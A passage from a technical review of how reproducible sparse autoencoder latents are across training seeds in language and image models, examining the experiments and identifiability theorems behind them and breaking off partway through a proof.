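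On Gemma 2 2B, Song and colleagues tried values of k from 20 to 640 and found that TopK agreement was highest at 80 and lower at 20 and 40. If uniqueness were the main influence, agreement should be highest at the smallest k. The exact position of the peak is uncertain with only two seeds, but the lower agreement at 20 and 40 suggests that too small a k also harms agreement. On Pythia-160M, agreement was highest at k = 20, the lowest value they tried, so a peak could lie below it.

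A mismatch between k and the number of active features would produce such a peak. When k is too small, latents have to mix features, and when it is too large, the extra latents can become near-duplicates that differ between runs. Song and colleagues support this account with a synthetic test. Eight of 40 directions were active at a time, and recovery of the true directions was best at k = 8. But the data had only eight dimensions, so any eight independent directions could reconstruct every activation exactly, and the peak might reflect the number of dimensions rather than the number of active features. Random directions would also score about 0.7 in this test.

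The mismatch account has another problem. *Sparse but Wrong* estimates 200 to 250 for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, about three times the value that gave the best agreement. Either at least one of the two methods estimates the true number poorly, or the answer depends on details such as dictionary size.

Another possible cause is that the last few latents included contribute little. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, raising k from 64 to 80 reduced the unexplained variance only from 10.8% to 9.8%. If many choices for these extra latents reduce the loss by nearly the same amount, the random initialisation can determine which one is learned. This would lower agreement at high k even if the loss had a single best dictionary.

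EleutherAI's blog post had proposed that feature absorption might explain the disagreement. In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over some of the cases a general latent would cover, and the general latent stops firing on them. Different seeds could absorb different cases. Paulo and Belrose later argued that absorption is not the main cause, because sparser codes and longer training increase absorption but also improve agreement between seeds.

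#### Why larger dictionaries agree less

The effect of dictionary size needs a separate explanation, because the limits on k from the spark and from coherence hardly depend on F. One possible explanation is that larger dictionaries have spare latents. In a synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data made from 80 true directions. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 with the true directions, but the score between runs was only 0.77, because each run found the true directions but used its spare latents differently. This is consistent with Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, whose guarantee weakens as the learned dictionary becomes larger than the true one.

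A larger dictionary also gives each latent fewer training examples. On average, a latent fires on a fraction k/F of the tokens, so doubling F at the same k halves the number of examples. This fits the finding that longer training increases overlap, but it cannot explain the effect of k, because raising k gives the average latent more examples.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima and add that the discontinuity of TopK may make it worse. Seed comparisons alone cannot distinguish local optima from a loss that leaves some directions almost undetermined. One could test for this by perturbing a trained SAE's decoder slightly in several different ways and resuming training from each copy. If the copies returned to the same dictionary, that dictionary would be a well-defined optimum, and the disagreement between seeds would come from reaching different optima. If the copies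 drifted apart while their losses stayed equal, the data and the loss would not determine the directions in which they differed.

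## Which latents fail to reappear, and what do they have in common?

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs to find out whether the choice of seed changes every latent a little or some latents completely, which a comparison of two or three runs can't show. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and k = 64. All of them were trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, with the same billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in initialisation.

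Each latent in one run has an estimated reappearance probability, which is the share of the other 95 runs that contain a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. A latent counts as stable if this share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. On average, a latent reappeared in 75% of runs. If every latent had that same chance of reappearing, nearly all would reappear in 66% to 84% of runs, and hardly any would be stable or unstable. Latents therefore differ widely in how likely they are to reappear, from almost never to almost always. The remaining 38% reappeared in about 60% of runs on average, and most comparisons between stable and unstable latents leave them out.

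The exact shares are less certain than the overall pattern. A second comparison in the same paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size, and the paper does not explain the difference. A stricter cosine threshold also shrinks the stable group and enlarges the unstable one.

Longer training removes only part of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues varied training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. This fits the curve that Paulo and Belrose extrapolated from nine runs, which also levelled off above zero.

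The share of unstable latents varies widely between models and layers. With 16,384 latents, it fell in GPT-2 from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, it never exceeded about 4%. Dictionary size had no consistent effect. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share at layer 4 of GPT-2 from 22% to 9%, but raised it at layer 7 of Pythia-160M from 6% to 47%.

### Reproducibility and reconstruction quality

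Gerasimov and colleagues also compared five kinds of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
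| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

At similar sparsity, the L1-trained SAEs were much more reproducible than the TopK SAEs but reconstructed worse, which Gerasimov and colleagues describe as a trade-off. At similar reconstruction quality, the L1-trained and JumpReLU SAEs were still more reproducible than TopK. The L1-trained SAE with 91 active latents explained about as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32 and had far fewer unstable latents. JumpReLU with 93 active latents matched TopK with 80 on explained variance and had a third as many unstable latents. In both comparisons, the more reproducible SAE used more active latents, so a small k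 does not by itself make a dictionary reproducible.

One likely reason is that codes that equally satisfy a TopK limit can have different L1 penalties, as in the earlier example of three directions in a plane.

These results agree with Paulo and Belrose's GPT-2 experiments but not with Song and colleagues' ranking. They also make dead latents a more plausible explanation for that ranking. Dead latents should count as unstable, so the L1-trained SAEs in the table can have had very few of them. However, the matching rule lets duplicate latents share one counterpart, which may make these SAEs look more stable than they are.

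### Rare latents that respond to spelling

Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Multiplying these rates by the number of latents in each group shows that, of the 64 latents active on a typical token, about 38 are stable, 3 are unstable and the rest are in between. Counting unmatched directions therefore overstates how much two runs differ in the latents they use.

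Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, report a related pattern in four language models. They weight each latent by its mean squared activation, which they call its energy. In the larger dictionaries, low-energy latents accounted for a substantial part of the disagreement between seeds.

To learn what stable and unstable latents respond to, Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent. Among the explanations that predicted firing reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of those for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one fires on reflexive pronouns. The difference is clear enough that GPT-5, given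 100 labelled explanations, sorted 88 of another 100 correctly without being told what the labels meant.

#### What happens when the latents are removed

Rare latents would have little effect on average even if each were important when it fired. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues compared zeroing N randomly chosen stable latents with zeroing 4N unstable ones. Stable latents fire about 2.4 times as often, so the unstable group had more activations in total. The researchers repeated the random choice ten times for each N and measured the SAE's explained variance and the effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

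Removing the unstable latents had little effect on either measure, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. The result persisted when each reconstruction was rescaled to its original length, so a loss of overall size does not explain it. But both measures average over all tokens, so a latent for a rare name could matter a great deal on the few tokens where that name occurs and still barely change the average.

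In a second experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues tested how well an SAE performs when most of its directions are reproducible. They pooled the directions from many runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear. After brief training on about two million tokens, an SAE that started from these directions had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. Most of the unstable latents are therefore unnecessary for that level of reconstruction. During training, however, some latents moved to less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reduce the loss.

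Unstable latents may lie in directions that the loss hardly constrains. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little, fewer latents were unstable, but explained variance dropped substantially. This fits the idea that a nearly flat loss, and not only separate local optima, causes part of the disagreement between training runs.

#### A randomly initialised network as a control

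Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether agreement between seeds could be an artefact of the training method, which might favour certain directions whatever the data. They trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, the stable group almost disappeared and unstable latents dominated. The method therefore does not produce reproducible directions from just any activations, although it could still favour some directions over others that fit a trained network equally well.

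Many latents from the random network also received written explanations that predicted their firing well, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a latent would reappear in another run.

### Different directions in a shared subspace

Although unstable latents rarely reappear one by one, their directions as a group are similar from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues first measured how many dimensions each group occupies, using the *effective rank*. To compute it, they divide the singular values of a matrix by their sum, which gives p₁, p₂ and so on, and then calculate

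exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective rank is r if r singular values are equal and the others are zero, and lower if those r values are unequal. Larger sets of directions tend to fill more dimensions, so the comparison used sets of equal size. The effective rank was about 65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 81% for stable ones.

They then took the leading r singular directions of one run's unstable latents and found that these described another run's unstable latents nearly as well as the original run's. They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was about 0.7, and almost as high on runs it was not trained on.

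This is good evidence of shared structure, but the shared region is large. An effective rank of 65% corresponds to about 500 dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would contain 65% of the squared length of a typical direction, so only overlap beyond that level counts as evidence. A shared region also doesn't have to contain a fixed set of features. Activations vary more along some directions than others, and this alone could draw latents from different runs into the same region. The classifier's success shows that the region differs from the one other latents occupy, but not why.

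#### A synthetic model of the mechanism

The synthetic dataset in which 20 of 100 directions lie in a shared subspace of dimension r = 2 shows how such a subspace could produce unstable latents. The directions have d = 32 dimensions, and each sample is the sum of k = 8 of them with equal weights.

On average, 1.6 of the eight directions in a sample lie in the plane, and about half of the samples contain two or more in-plane directions. These directions sum to a single vector in the plane. Two latents, one on each side of that vector, can reproduce it regardless of which original directions were summed. Such samples therefore provide little information about the original directions.

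Unlike the generic directions, those learned in the plane seldom reappeared. But the subspaces they occupied were more similar across seeds than random subspaces would be, so the SAEs had found the plane even though they learned different directions within it.

The samples did contain some information about those directions. About a third of them include exactly one direction from the plane, which an SAE with different directions in the plane may need two latents to reproduce. Gerasimov and colleagues used a related observation to recover part of the missing information:

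1. They selected samples on which exactly one unstable latent fired.
2. They subtracted the contributions of all the other latents from the activation, leaving a vector close to one of the original directions in the plane.
3. They sorted these vectors into 20 clusters and replaced the unstable decoder directions with the cluster centres.

The new directions were much closer to the original ones. But when Gerasimov and colleagues froze the new directions and retrained the encoder, the explained variance did not improve. In this example, at least some of the ambiguity comes from the SAE's training objective, because the data contain more information about the directions than the SAE learned.

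The comparison with GPT-2 is loose, because the synthetic subspace has 2 of 32 dimensions, while GPT-2's unstable latents spread over about 500 of 768. All the synthetic features are also equally common, so the model doesn't explain why unstable latents fire less often. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a possible mechanism, which may not account for every unstable latent.

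A shortage of examples is not a convincing alternative explanation. A latent that fires on 0.18% of tokens fires about 1.8 million times in a billion tokens, and most of the instability remained after ten times as much training. The rarest latents have far fewer examples than average, though, so a shortage could still affect some of them.

#### A possible source in the attention layers

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the shared region may come partly from attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that the outputs of attention layers have an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for feedforward outputs and the residual stream. Much of the reduction in attention layers comes from their final step, which multiplies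 the combined outputs of the heads by a matrix that strongly shrinks some directions.

The 60% for activations is close to the 65% for the decoder directions of unstable latents, but to connect them, one would have to show that the two subspaces overlap. Dictionaries can probably also disagree without low-rank activations. Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of latents were shared on the output of a feedforward block, and Wang and colleagues found that this kind of activation had nearly full rank in the models they measured.

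The evidence for a link with dead latents is stronger. Llama Scope SAEs had more dead latents wherever the activations had a lower effective rank. In an SAE with about a million latents, initialising the decoder directions within the subspace where the activations vary most, combined with a change of optimiser, reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. Wang and colleagues still consider the causal mechanism unresolved.

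### Concepts without preferred directions

The synthetic model has true directions that the SAE fails to find, but some concepts may have no single correct set of directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the days of the week around a circle and years along a helix. They call such curves and surfaces concept manifolds, and argue that different SAE runs can divide the same manifold in different but equally valid ways.

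For example, four latents at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly, with at most two active at a time. The same is true if all four are rotated by 20°. If the points are evenly spread around the circle, the average L1 penalty is also the same, so the loss does not favour either set. Real data may favour one set, though. For instance, if the activations for the seven days of the week form tight clusters, latents that point at the clusters need fewer active units.

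The 0.7 matching rule would not detect this disagreement in a plane, so some latents that count as stable may belong to small subspaces with no preferred directions. The rule can detect the disagreement in higher dimensions. Suppose that a concept fills a sphere in ten dimensions and that each run represents it with 20 latents, two for each of ten perpendicular axes. If the runs choose their axes at random, only about one latent in six will have a match.

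Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found that reconstructing each manifold took considerably more latents than the manifold had dimensions. In the manifold of years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade. This overlap leaves more freedom in the choice of latents than a minimal set of axes would. The SAEs that Michaud and colleagues trained on a circle have the same freedom, since one could rotate all their latents together.

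Bhalla and colleagues also compared the SAEs across designs, but not across seeds. Decoder directions agreed only weakly, while the latents' responses to points on a given manifold agreed strongly. Bhalla and colleagues point out that some of this strong agreement is expected, because any SAE that reconstructs the activations well must preserve their shape. Their geometric argument for why seeds disagree is sound, but nobody has yet tested it directly on the latents that fail to reappear.

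Their theorem does not fill this gap. It assumes that a manifold lies in an m-dimensional subspace and that the dictionary already contains m latents spanning that subspace. If the coherence is below 1/(2m − 1) and the reconstruction error is small, an idealised encoder represents the whole manifold accurately with those latents. This is the coherence test with m in place of k, which makes it much easier to pass. For a circle, m = 2, so the coherence must still be below 1/3. The theorem also does not imply that two training runs will learn the same m latents.

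The concepts also differ, since Bhalla and colleagues studied manifolds for concepts such as temperature, age and colour, while most unstable latents in GPT-2 respond to spelling. Michaud and colleagues found closely spaced latents for single letters in Gemma 2, which is some evidence that spelling has a manifold too. One could connect the two accounts by measuring the reappearance probability of the latents that cover a known manifold.

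### When a direction reappears but the latent behaves differently

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two SAEs can both reconstruct the data exactly and each contain a latent with the same decoder direction, even though the two latents never fire on the same input. These latents would count as a match by direction, but a monitor that used one could not replace a monitor that used the other.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how often latents matched across seeds have the same effect on an image encoder's output, using DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the activations, did the same separately for its match, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first.

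Across three settings, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE whose decoder directions stayed random. A rule that predicts a pass when the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71 was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs.

The 0.7 rule is much more lenient than Li's criterion. Li's criterion would require a decoder cosine of at least 0.87 if applied to the two latents' contributions before later layers process them, even when their activations are perfectly proportional. The 52% stability rate in GPT-2 is therefore strong evidence that training repeatedly finds roughly the same directions, but it probably overstates how many latents are interchangeable between runs. Li's figures don't show by how much, because they come from image models and L1-trained SAEs.

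For the unstable latents, the evidence supports at most a unique subspace. That could be enough for some edits, such as removing everything the model represents in that subspace. But a subspace of several hundred dimensions contains too much for a person to interpret as one concept, and a monitor that tracks a single latent in it would still depend on the seed.

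## Does training a TopK autoencoder meet the premises of the uniqueness theorem?

Song and colleagues argue that theory predicts the high agreement they found between TopK SAEs. They start from the theorem of Hillar and Sommer, by which enough k-sparse data determine a dictionary that satisfies the spark condition. In their account, training a TopK SAE pushes it towards everything the theorem requires. The TopK step limits each code to k active latents, and training drives the reconstruction error towards zero. The spark condition is supposed to follow from a *round-trip property*, which for an encoder E is

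E(Dz) = z for every k-sparse code z

In words, decoding any k-sparse code and encoding the result gives back the same code.

To prove that this implies the spark condition, suppose that the round trip holds but spark(D) ≤ 2k. Then some nonzero vector h with at most 2k nonzero entries satisfies Dh = 0. Splitting h in two, as in the proof of the spark theorem, gives two different k-sparse codes z and z′ with the same reconstruction, x = Dz = Dz′. By the round trip, the encoder would have to return both z and z′ for x, which is impossible because it gives only one output for each input. Therefore spark(D) > 2k.

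Song and colleagues derive the round trip, E(Dz) = z for every k-sparse code z, from two conditions on the training data. The first is zero reconstruction error, DE(x) = x for every training activation x. The second, which they call reachability, is that every k-sparse code is the encoder's output for some training activation. By reachability, any k-sparse code z has a training activation x with E(x) = z. Zero reconstruction error then gives Dz = DE(x) = x, so E(Dz) = E(x) = z.

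If one SAE meets both conditions, its training data include the samples needed for the Hillar–Sommer theorem. Any second SAE with the same number of latents, k active latents and zero error on those data must have the same dictionary, up to order and scale. Hillar and Sommer require only one of the two dictionaries to satisfy the spark condition, whereas Song and colleagues require both to.

### Codes that the encoder never returns

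Activation values vary continuously, so there are infinitely many k-sparse codes, and no finite training set can satisfy reachability. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify reachability on finite data and propose approximating it with diverse training data.

The approximation omits the essential part of the condition, which concerns codes that the encoder never returns. With zero error, decoding and re-encoding any code that the encoder returns on the training data gives the same code, whatever the spark. Suppose that latents 1 and 2 have the same direction and the encoder always uses latent 1. Reconstruction can be perfect, and every returned code is recovered, yet the spark is 2. Recovery fails only for codes that use latent 2, which the encoder never returns.

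Training does not test such codes either. The loss compares real activations with their reconstructions, and training never decodes an arbitrary code and encodes the result.

The property also covers codes with negative entries, which a ReLU encoder cannot produce. If we restrict it to nonnegative codes, the same proof shows that nonnegative k-sparse codes are unique. Uniqueness for nonnegative codes is a weaker condition than the spark condition that the Hillar–Sommer theorem assumes.

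Almost any decoder still satisfies the spark condition when 2k ≤ N. The premises of zero error and enough data are harder to meet.

### Why a one-step encoder cannot complete the round trip

The encoder in Song and colleagues' proof takes the inner product of x with each decoder direction and keeps the k largest in absolute value. If two latents are active with strengths a and b, and the cosine between their directions is c, the encoder computes the first latent's strength as a + bc instead of a. The round trip therefore requires c = 0 for every pair of latents that can be active together, which for k ≥ 2 means every pair. At most N directions can be mutually perpendicular in N dimensions, so no dictionary with more latents than dimensions has the round-trip property with this encoder.

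A real TopK SAE learns its encoder weights separately, but they still cannot recover every latent's strength exactly when F > N. Let wᵢ be the encoder weights of latent i. When latent i is active, its activation is wᵢ·x plus a constant. For this activation to match the latent's strength, wᵢ·dᵢ must equal 1, and for it to keep matching as the strength of any other latent j varies, wᵢ·dⱼ must equal 0 for every j ≠ i. But when F > N, the directions are linearly dependent, so c₁d₁ + … + c_F d_F = 0 with at least one nonzero coefficient, say cᵢ. Taking the inner product of this sum with wᵢ gives cᵢ = 0, a contradiction.

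Nonnegative two-latent codes are unique in the earlier dictionary of three coordinate axes and d₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, so the activation contains the information needed to identify the code. But a single linear step followed by a selection step cannot extract it. For latent 4 not to respond to any of the axes, its encoder weights would all have to be zero, and then it could not respond to d₄ either.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a result of this kind for ReLU encoders. It compares an SAE with *sparse coding*, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each input. An SAE instead learns one function and applies it to all inputs, an approach called amortised inference. The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the best codes such a function can produce and the optimal codes.

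Their proof concerns the F × F matrix WD, which maps a true code to the encoder's values before the ReLU. If only latent j is active, the values for the other latents must be zero or negative, so that the ReLU outputs zero for them. But if latents i and j are both active, a negative contribution from j would reduce the value for i below its true strength, so each latent's contribution to every other must be exactly zero. WD must therefore be diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal, which would give it rank F. This is impossible because its rank is at most N, which is less than F. O'Neill and colleagues leave TopK encoders to future work, but the argument from linear dependence above covers them.

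The conflict arises even without testing every possible code. Suppose the data come from a dictionary with spark above 2k and include k + 1 random samples for every support, which is enough for the Hillar–Sommer theorem to apply. If a TopK SAE reconstructed these data perfectly, it would have to return the true codes, up to order and scale. The k + 1 samples for each support would then force the products wᵢ·dⱼ to take the impossible values. So, ignoring the decoder's bias, no amount of training can bring a TopK SAE with k ≥ 2 and F > N to zero error on such data.

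Song and colleagues' implication is therefore correct for an ideal SAE, whose encoder can find the sparse code of any input. An encoder could do this if it used an exact search instead of the single linear step. With the usual encoder, an SAE never satisfies the premises if it has more latents than dimensions and at least two active latents.

#### How much the encoder loses

A proof that exact recovery is impossible does not establish how large the errors are. O'Neill and colleagues emphasise that their result concerns the worst case. Earlier theorems show that when the codes are random, a ReLU encoder that starts close enough to the true dictionary can identify the active latents with high probability. Those theorems allow occasional failures and approximate values.

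To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues made data from 16 directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. When they supplied the true dictionary, adding a hidden layer to the SAE's encoder raised the correlation between inferred and true codes by nearly 10%, and optimising the code separately for each input, starting from the SAE's output, raised it further. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the SAE by about 10% on the directions and slightly more on the codes. A weak encoder can therefore harm the decoder too, because training fits the decoder to the encoder's codes.

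They also trained encoders to predict the true codes of a larger problem, with 1,000 directions in 200 dimensions and 20 active. The SAE encoder again did worse than networks with a hidden layer, by a somewhat wider margin.

On layer 9 of GPT-2 small, adding a hidden layer to an SAE's ReLU encoder reduced the normalised squared error only slightly, from 0.061 with about 36 active latents to 0.055 with 31. The larger encoder may also have had a gap, so this comparison does not put an upper limit on the encoder's share of the error. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that closing the gap requires both a sufficiently expressive encoder and good enough training. Even a perfect encoder would leave some error if the activations are not exactly k-sparse in any dictionary of the chosen size.

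### How far the sample count reaches

The version of the theorem that Song and colleagues cite uses k·C(F, k)² samples. Their main synthetic experiment has F = 16 and k = 3, which gives 560 possible supports and therefore 3 × 560² = 940,800 samples, but they used 50,000. For an SAE with 4,096 latents and k = 40, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ samples.

This number of samples is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary trained on fewer may still be uniquely determined. For example, when k = 1 and F = 16, the formula gives 256 samples, but 16 are enough.

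Hillar and Sommer's smaller count, for random samples, is more relevant to the experiment. It requires four samples from each support, or 2,240 in total. The experiment draws 50,000 samples at random, an average of 89 per support, so the chance that any support gets fewer than four is negligible. The synthetic data therefore determine the dictionary, even though they fall far short of the larger count.

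This argument does not extend to language models. Even the smaller count is about 10⁶⁷ samples for Song and colleagues' most reproducible SAE on Pythia-160M, which had k = 20.

Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns gives a rough lower limit on the samples needed. A dictionary of unit-length directions has F(N − 1) free parameters. Each sample provides N equations but adds k unknown activation values, so it takes at least F(N − 1)/(N − k) samples to have as many equations as unknowns. That is 23 samples for the synthetic case. For 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions with k = 40, it is about 4,300, whereas the smaller sufficient count is about 10⁹⁸. A real SAE could need any number in this range, so the theorem is not evidence for or against the claim that a given training set determines the dictionary.

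### What the synthetic runs test

In the main experiment, Song and colleagues drew 16 random directions in eight dimensions and combined three at a time. The spark of these directions is 9 with probability 1, which exceeds 2k = 6. The TopK SAE had a recovery score of 0.97 and the L1-trained SAE 0.63, on a scale where chance is about 0.6 and perfect recovery is 1.

Song and colleagues take this difference as confirmation of the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain it. Both SAEs were trained on the same data, which determine the dictionary, and the theorem gives no reason why only one should recover it when neither can reach zero error. A more direct explanation is that the TopK SAE was given the true number of active directions, while the L1 penalty only encourages small activations and is traded off against error. The result is good evidence that a TopK SAE can come close to the true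 dictionary on an easy problem with the right settings.

It is also unclear whether the trained encoder kept negative values. Song and colleagues mention a ReLU when they describe the TopK architecture, but the encoder in their proof keeps negative values. The true activation values were Gaussian, so about half were negative. An encoder with a ReLU would need two opposite latents for each direction, 32 in all, to represent both signs.

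Wang and colleagues, who developed the SAE that learns its latents in a fixed order, repeated the experiment with 32 directions in 16 dimensions. When all directions were about equally common, TopK's recovery score was about 0.9, compared with roughly 0.5 for chance.

#### The wrong size or the wrong k

The other experiments deliberately violate the theorem's premises. The theorem assumes two dictionaries of the same size, so it does not apply when the SAE has 80 latents for 800 true directions. Another experiment divided the true directions into groups and let only members of the same group be active together. Going from one group to 100 raised the agreement between runs from 0.62 to 0.67 but did not change how well the runs recovered the true directions.

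Song and colleagues tested the effect of choosing the wrong k. Recovery peaked at the true value of eight, falling steeply below it and gently above it. They recommend choosing a k up to 1.5 times the best guess when the true number is unknown. But their data violate the spark condition, which requires a spark above 16, because that is impossible in eight dimensions. The chance level in this test is also high, so the experiment only weakly supports the specific range they recommend.

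#### Common and rare features

Word frequencies in language follow a Zipf distribution, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. Song and colleagues imitated this by dividing the 800 directions into ten groups of 80 and making the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest. The SAE again had 80 latents. The number of latents matched to each group grew faster than the group's frequency, roughly as frequency to the power 1.34. By that rule, the most common group gets about 36 latents for its 80 directions, and the rarest gets fewer than two. Groups with more latents were also recovered better.

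In a larger experiment with 1,000 latents and 400,000 true directions, frequently active latents were also more consistent between runs. Song and colleagues found the same relationship in Pythia-160M, where the average cosine similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the least active group to 0.96 for the most active.

The theorem requires exact reconstruction of every sample, but training minimises average error, which can be low even if the SAE completely misses a rare feature. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the relative error of each true feature's contribution over the inputs where it is active, then average these errors with equal weight for each feature. In their Zipf experiments, this measure tracked recovery of the true dictionary much better than ordinary squared error. Nobody can compute it for a language model, though, because it requires the true features.

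Song and colleagues propose agreement between runs as a proxy for recovery when the true dictionary is unknown, and describe it as a practical lower bound on recovery. The bound held in their experiments but not in those of Wang and colleagues, whose ordinary TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 with one another but only 0.48 with the 100 true directions. The runs had partly converged on the same wrong directions, although the true dictionary satisfied the spark condition and every SAE had the right size and k. High agreement between trained TopK SAEs is therefore not evidence that the uniqueness theorem applies, because training can produce the same errors from different seeds.

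## Is it enough that the conditions hold for combinations that occur?

The classical conditions cover every set of k latents, but a trained SAE uses only a tiny share of these sets. With 4,096 latents and k = 40, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible sets, and a training run on 512 million tokens can produce at most 512 million of them. Nelson and colleagues therefore place conditions only on latents that are active together in the SAE's own codes, which makes the conditions possible to check on a trained SAE. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a sparse-recovery guarantee applies to a trained network only after such a check.

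### The same dictionary with different codes

Nelson and colleagues state near-identifiability for two independently trained SAEs with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. It holds if some signed permutation Π (a reordering of the latents with possible changes of sign) gives

‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

The definition requires only that tolerances ε_z and ε_D exist. Because decoder directions have unit length and activations are limited in size, large enough tolerances always exist. The term therefore means little until someone states how large the tolerances are.

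The two inequalities are separate because agreement on the dictionary does not imply agreement on the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary whose first k directions are perpendicular axes. Two more directions lie in the plane of the last two axes, for example (1, 0.5)/√1.25 and (0.5, 1)/√1.25, and the rest lie in the space spanned by the k axes. Every reconstruction has one code that uses the k axes and another that replaces the last two axes with the slanted pair. For instance, the point (1, 1) in the plane needs activations of 1 and 1 on the axes, or about 0.75 and 0.75 on the slanted pair. Given any encoder, one can decode its output and rewrite the result in either form without changing the reconstruction. If the reconstruction has a component in the plane, at least one of the two forms activates different latents from the original code.

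This dictionary is very unusual, although Nelson and colleagues call it "generic". Its spark is at most 3, and all its directions lie in a k-dimensional subspace. With k = 40, it could reconstruct 768-dimensional activations well only if they nearly fitted into 40 dimensions. The rewritten code may also contain negative activations, which a TopK SAE cannot output. The theorem settles the question in principle, but only measurements can show whether trained dictionaries have the same problem.

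### The approximate RIP

Draw two inputs independently and let S be the union of their supports. The dictionary satisfies the *approximate restricted isometry property* (aRIP) at level δ if, for almost every such pair, the ordinary RIP inequality holds with constant δ for every vector whose nonzero entries all lie in S. If δ < 1, two different codes with observed supports cannot have the same reconstruction.

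The aRIP is much weaker than the ordinary RIP. For Garfinkle and Hillar's six directions in five dimensions, the ordinary RIP fails for k = 2, but the aRIP holds with δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82, if only neighbouring pairs on the circle occur and the sixth direction is scaled to unit length.

However, the aRIP still constrains latents that never fire together. Because the two inputs are independent, any two latents that ever fire appear together in some union, so δ must be at least the absolute cosine between them. Near-duplicates with a cosine of 0.97, or near-opposites with a cosine of −0.97, force δ to be at least 0.97 even if no input activates both. So the low coherence that Costa and colleagues measured among latents used together is not enough for the aRIP.

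One could instead build the decoder so that the condition holds for all combinations. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves, under assumptions on the decoder's construction, that any 2k of its directions are linearly independent, so every k-sparse code is unique whether or not it occurs in the data. The result applies to an ideal decoding method that searches for the sparsest code, not to a one-step encoder.

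### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem of Nelson and colleagues compares two SAEs of the same size. It assumes that inputs have length at most B and that both SAEs meet four conditions:

1. The aRIP holds at some level δ < 1.
2. The supports are *sufficiently rich*. For every latent i, two observed supports have only i in common, and for every pair i and j, two disjoint observed supports contain one each.
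3. The activations are *sufficiently diverse*. For every observed support, the activation values fill a region of positive volume in k dimensions.
4. The reconstruction error is at most ε on every input, and ε is below a ceiling that depends on δ, k and the diversity of the data.

The theorem concludes that each direction of one dictionary matches a direction of the other, up to sign, to within

2C·η, where η = 2√k·ε/(ζ√(1 − δ))

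C depends only on δ and is at least 3, and ζ measures the diversity of the activations. The matched codes differ by at most

2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k·C·η(B + ε)/(1 − δ)

Both bounds shrink to zero with ε if everything else stays fixed.

The proof treats each support as a flat patch, the k-dimensional subspace spanned by its directions.

- **Matching the patches.** Diversity provides k inputs that share a support S₁ in the first SAE and a support T₁ in the second, and whose codes point in k well-separated directions. Both SAEs reconstruct these inputs to within ε, so their two patches nearly coincide.
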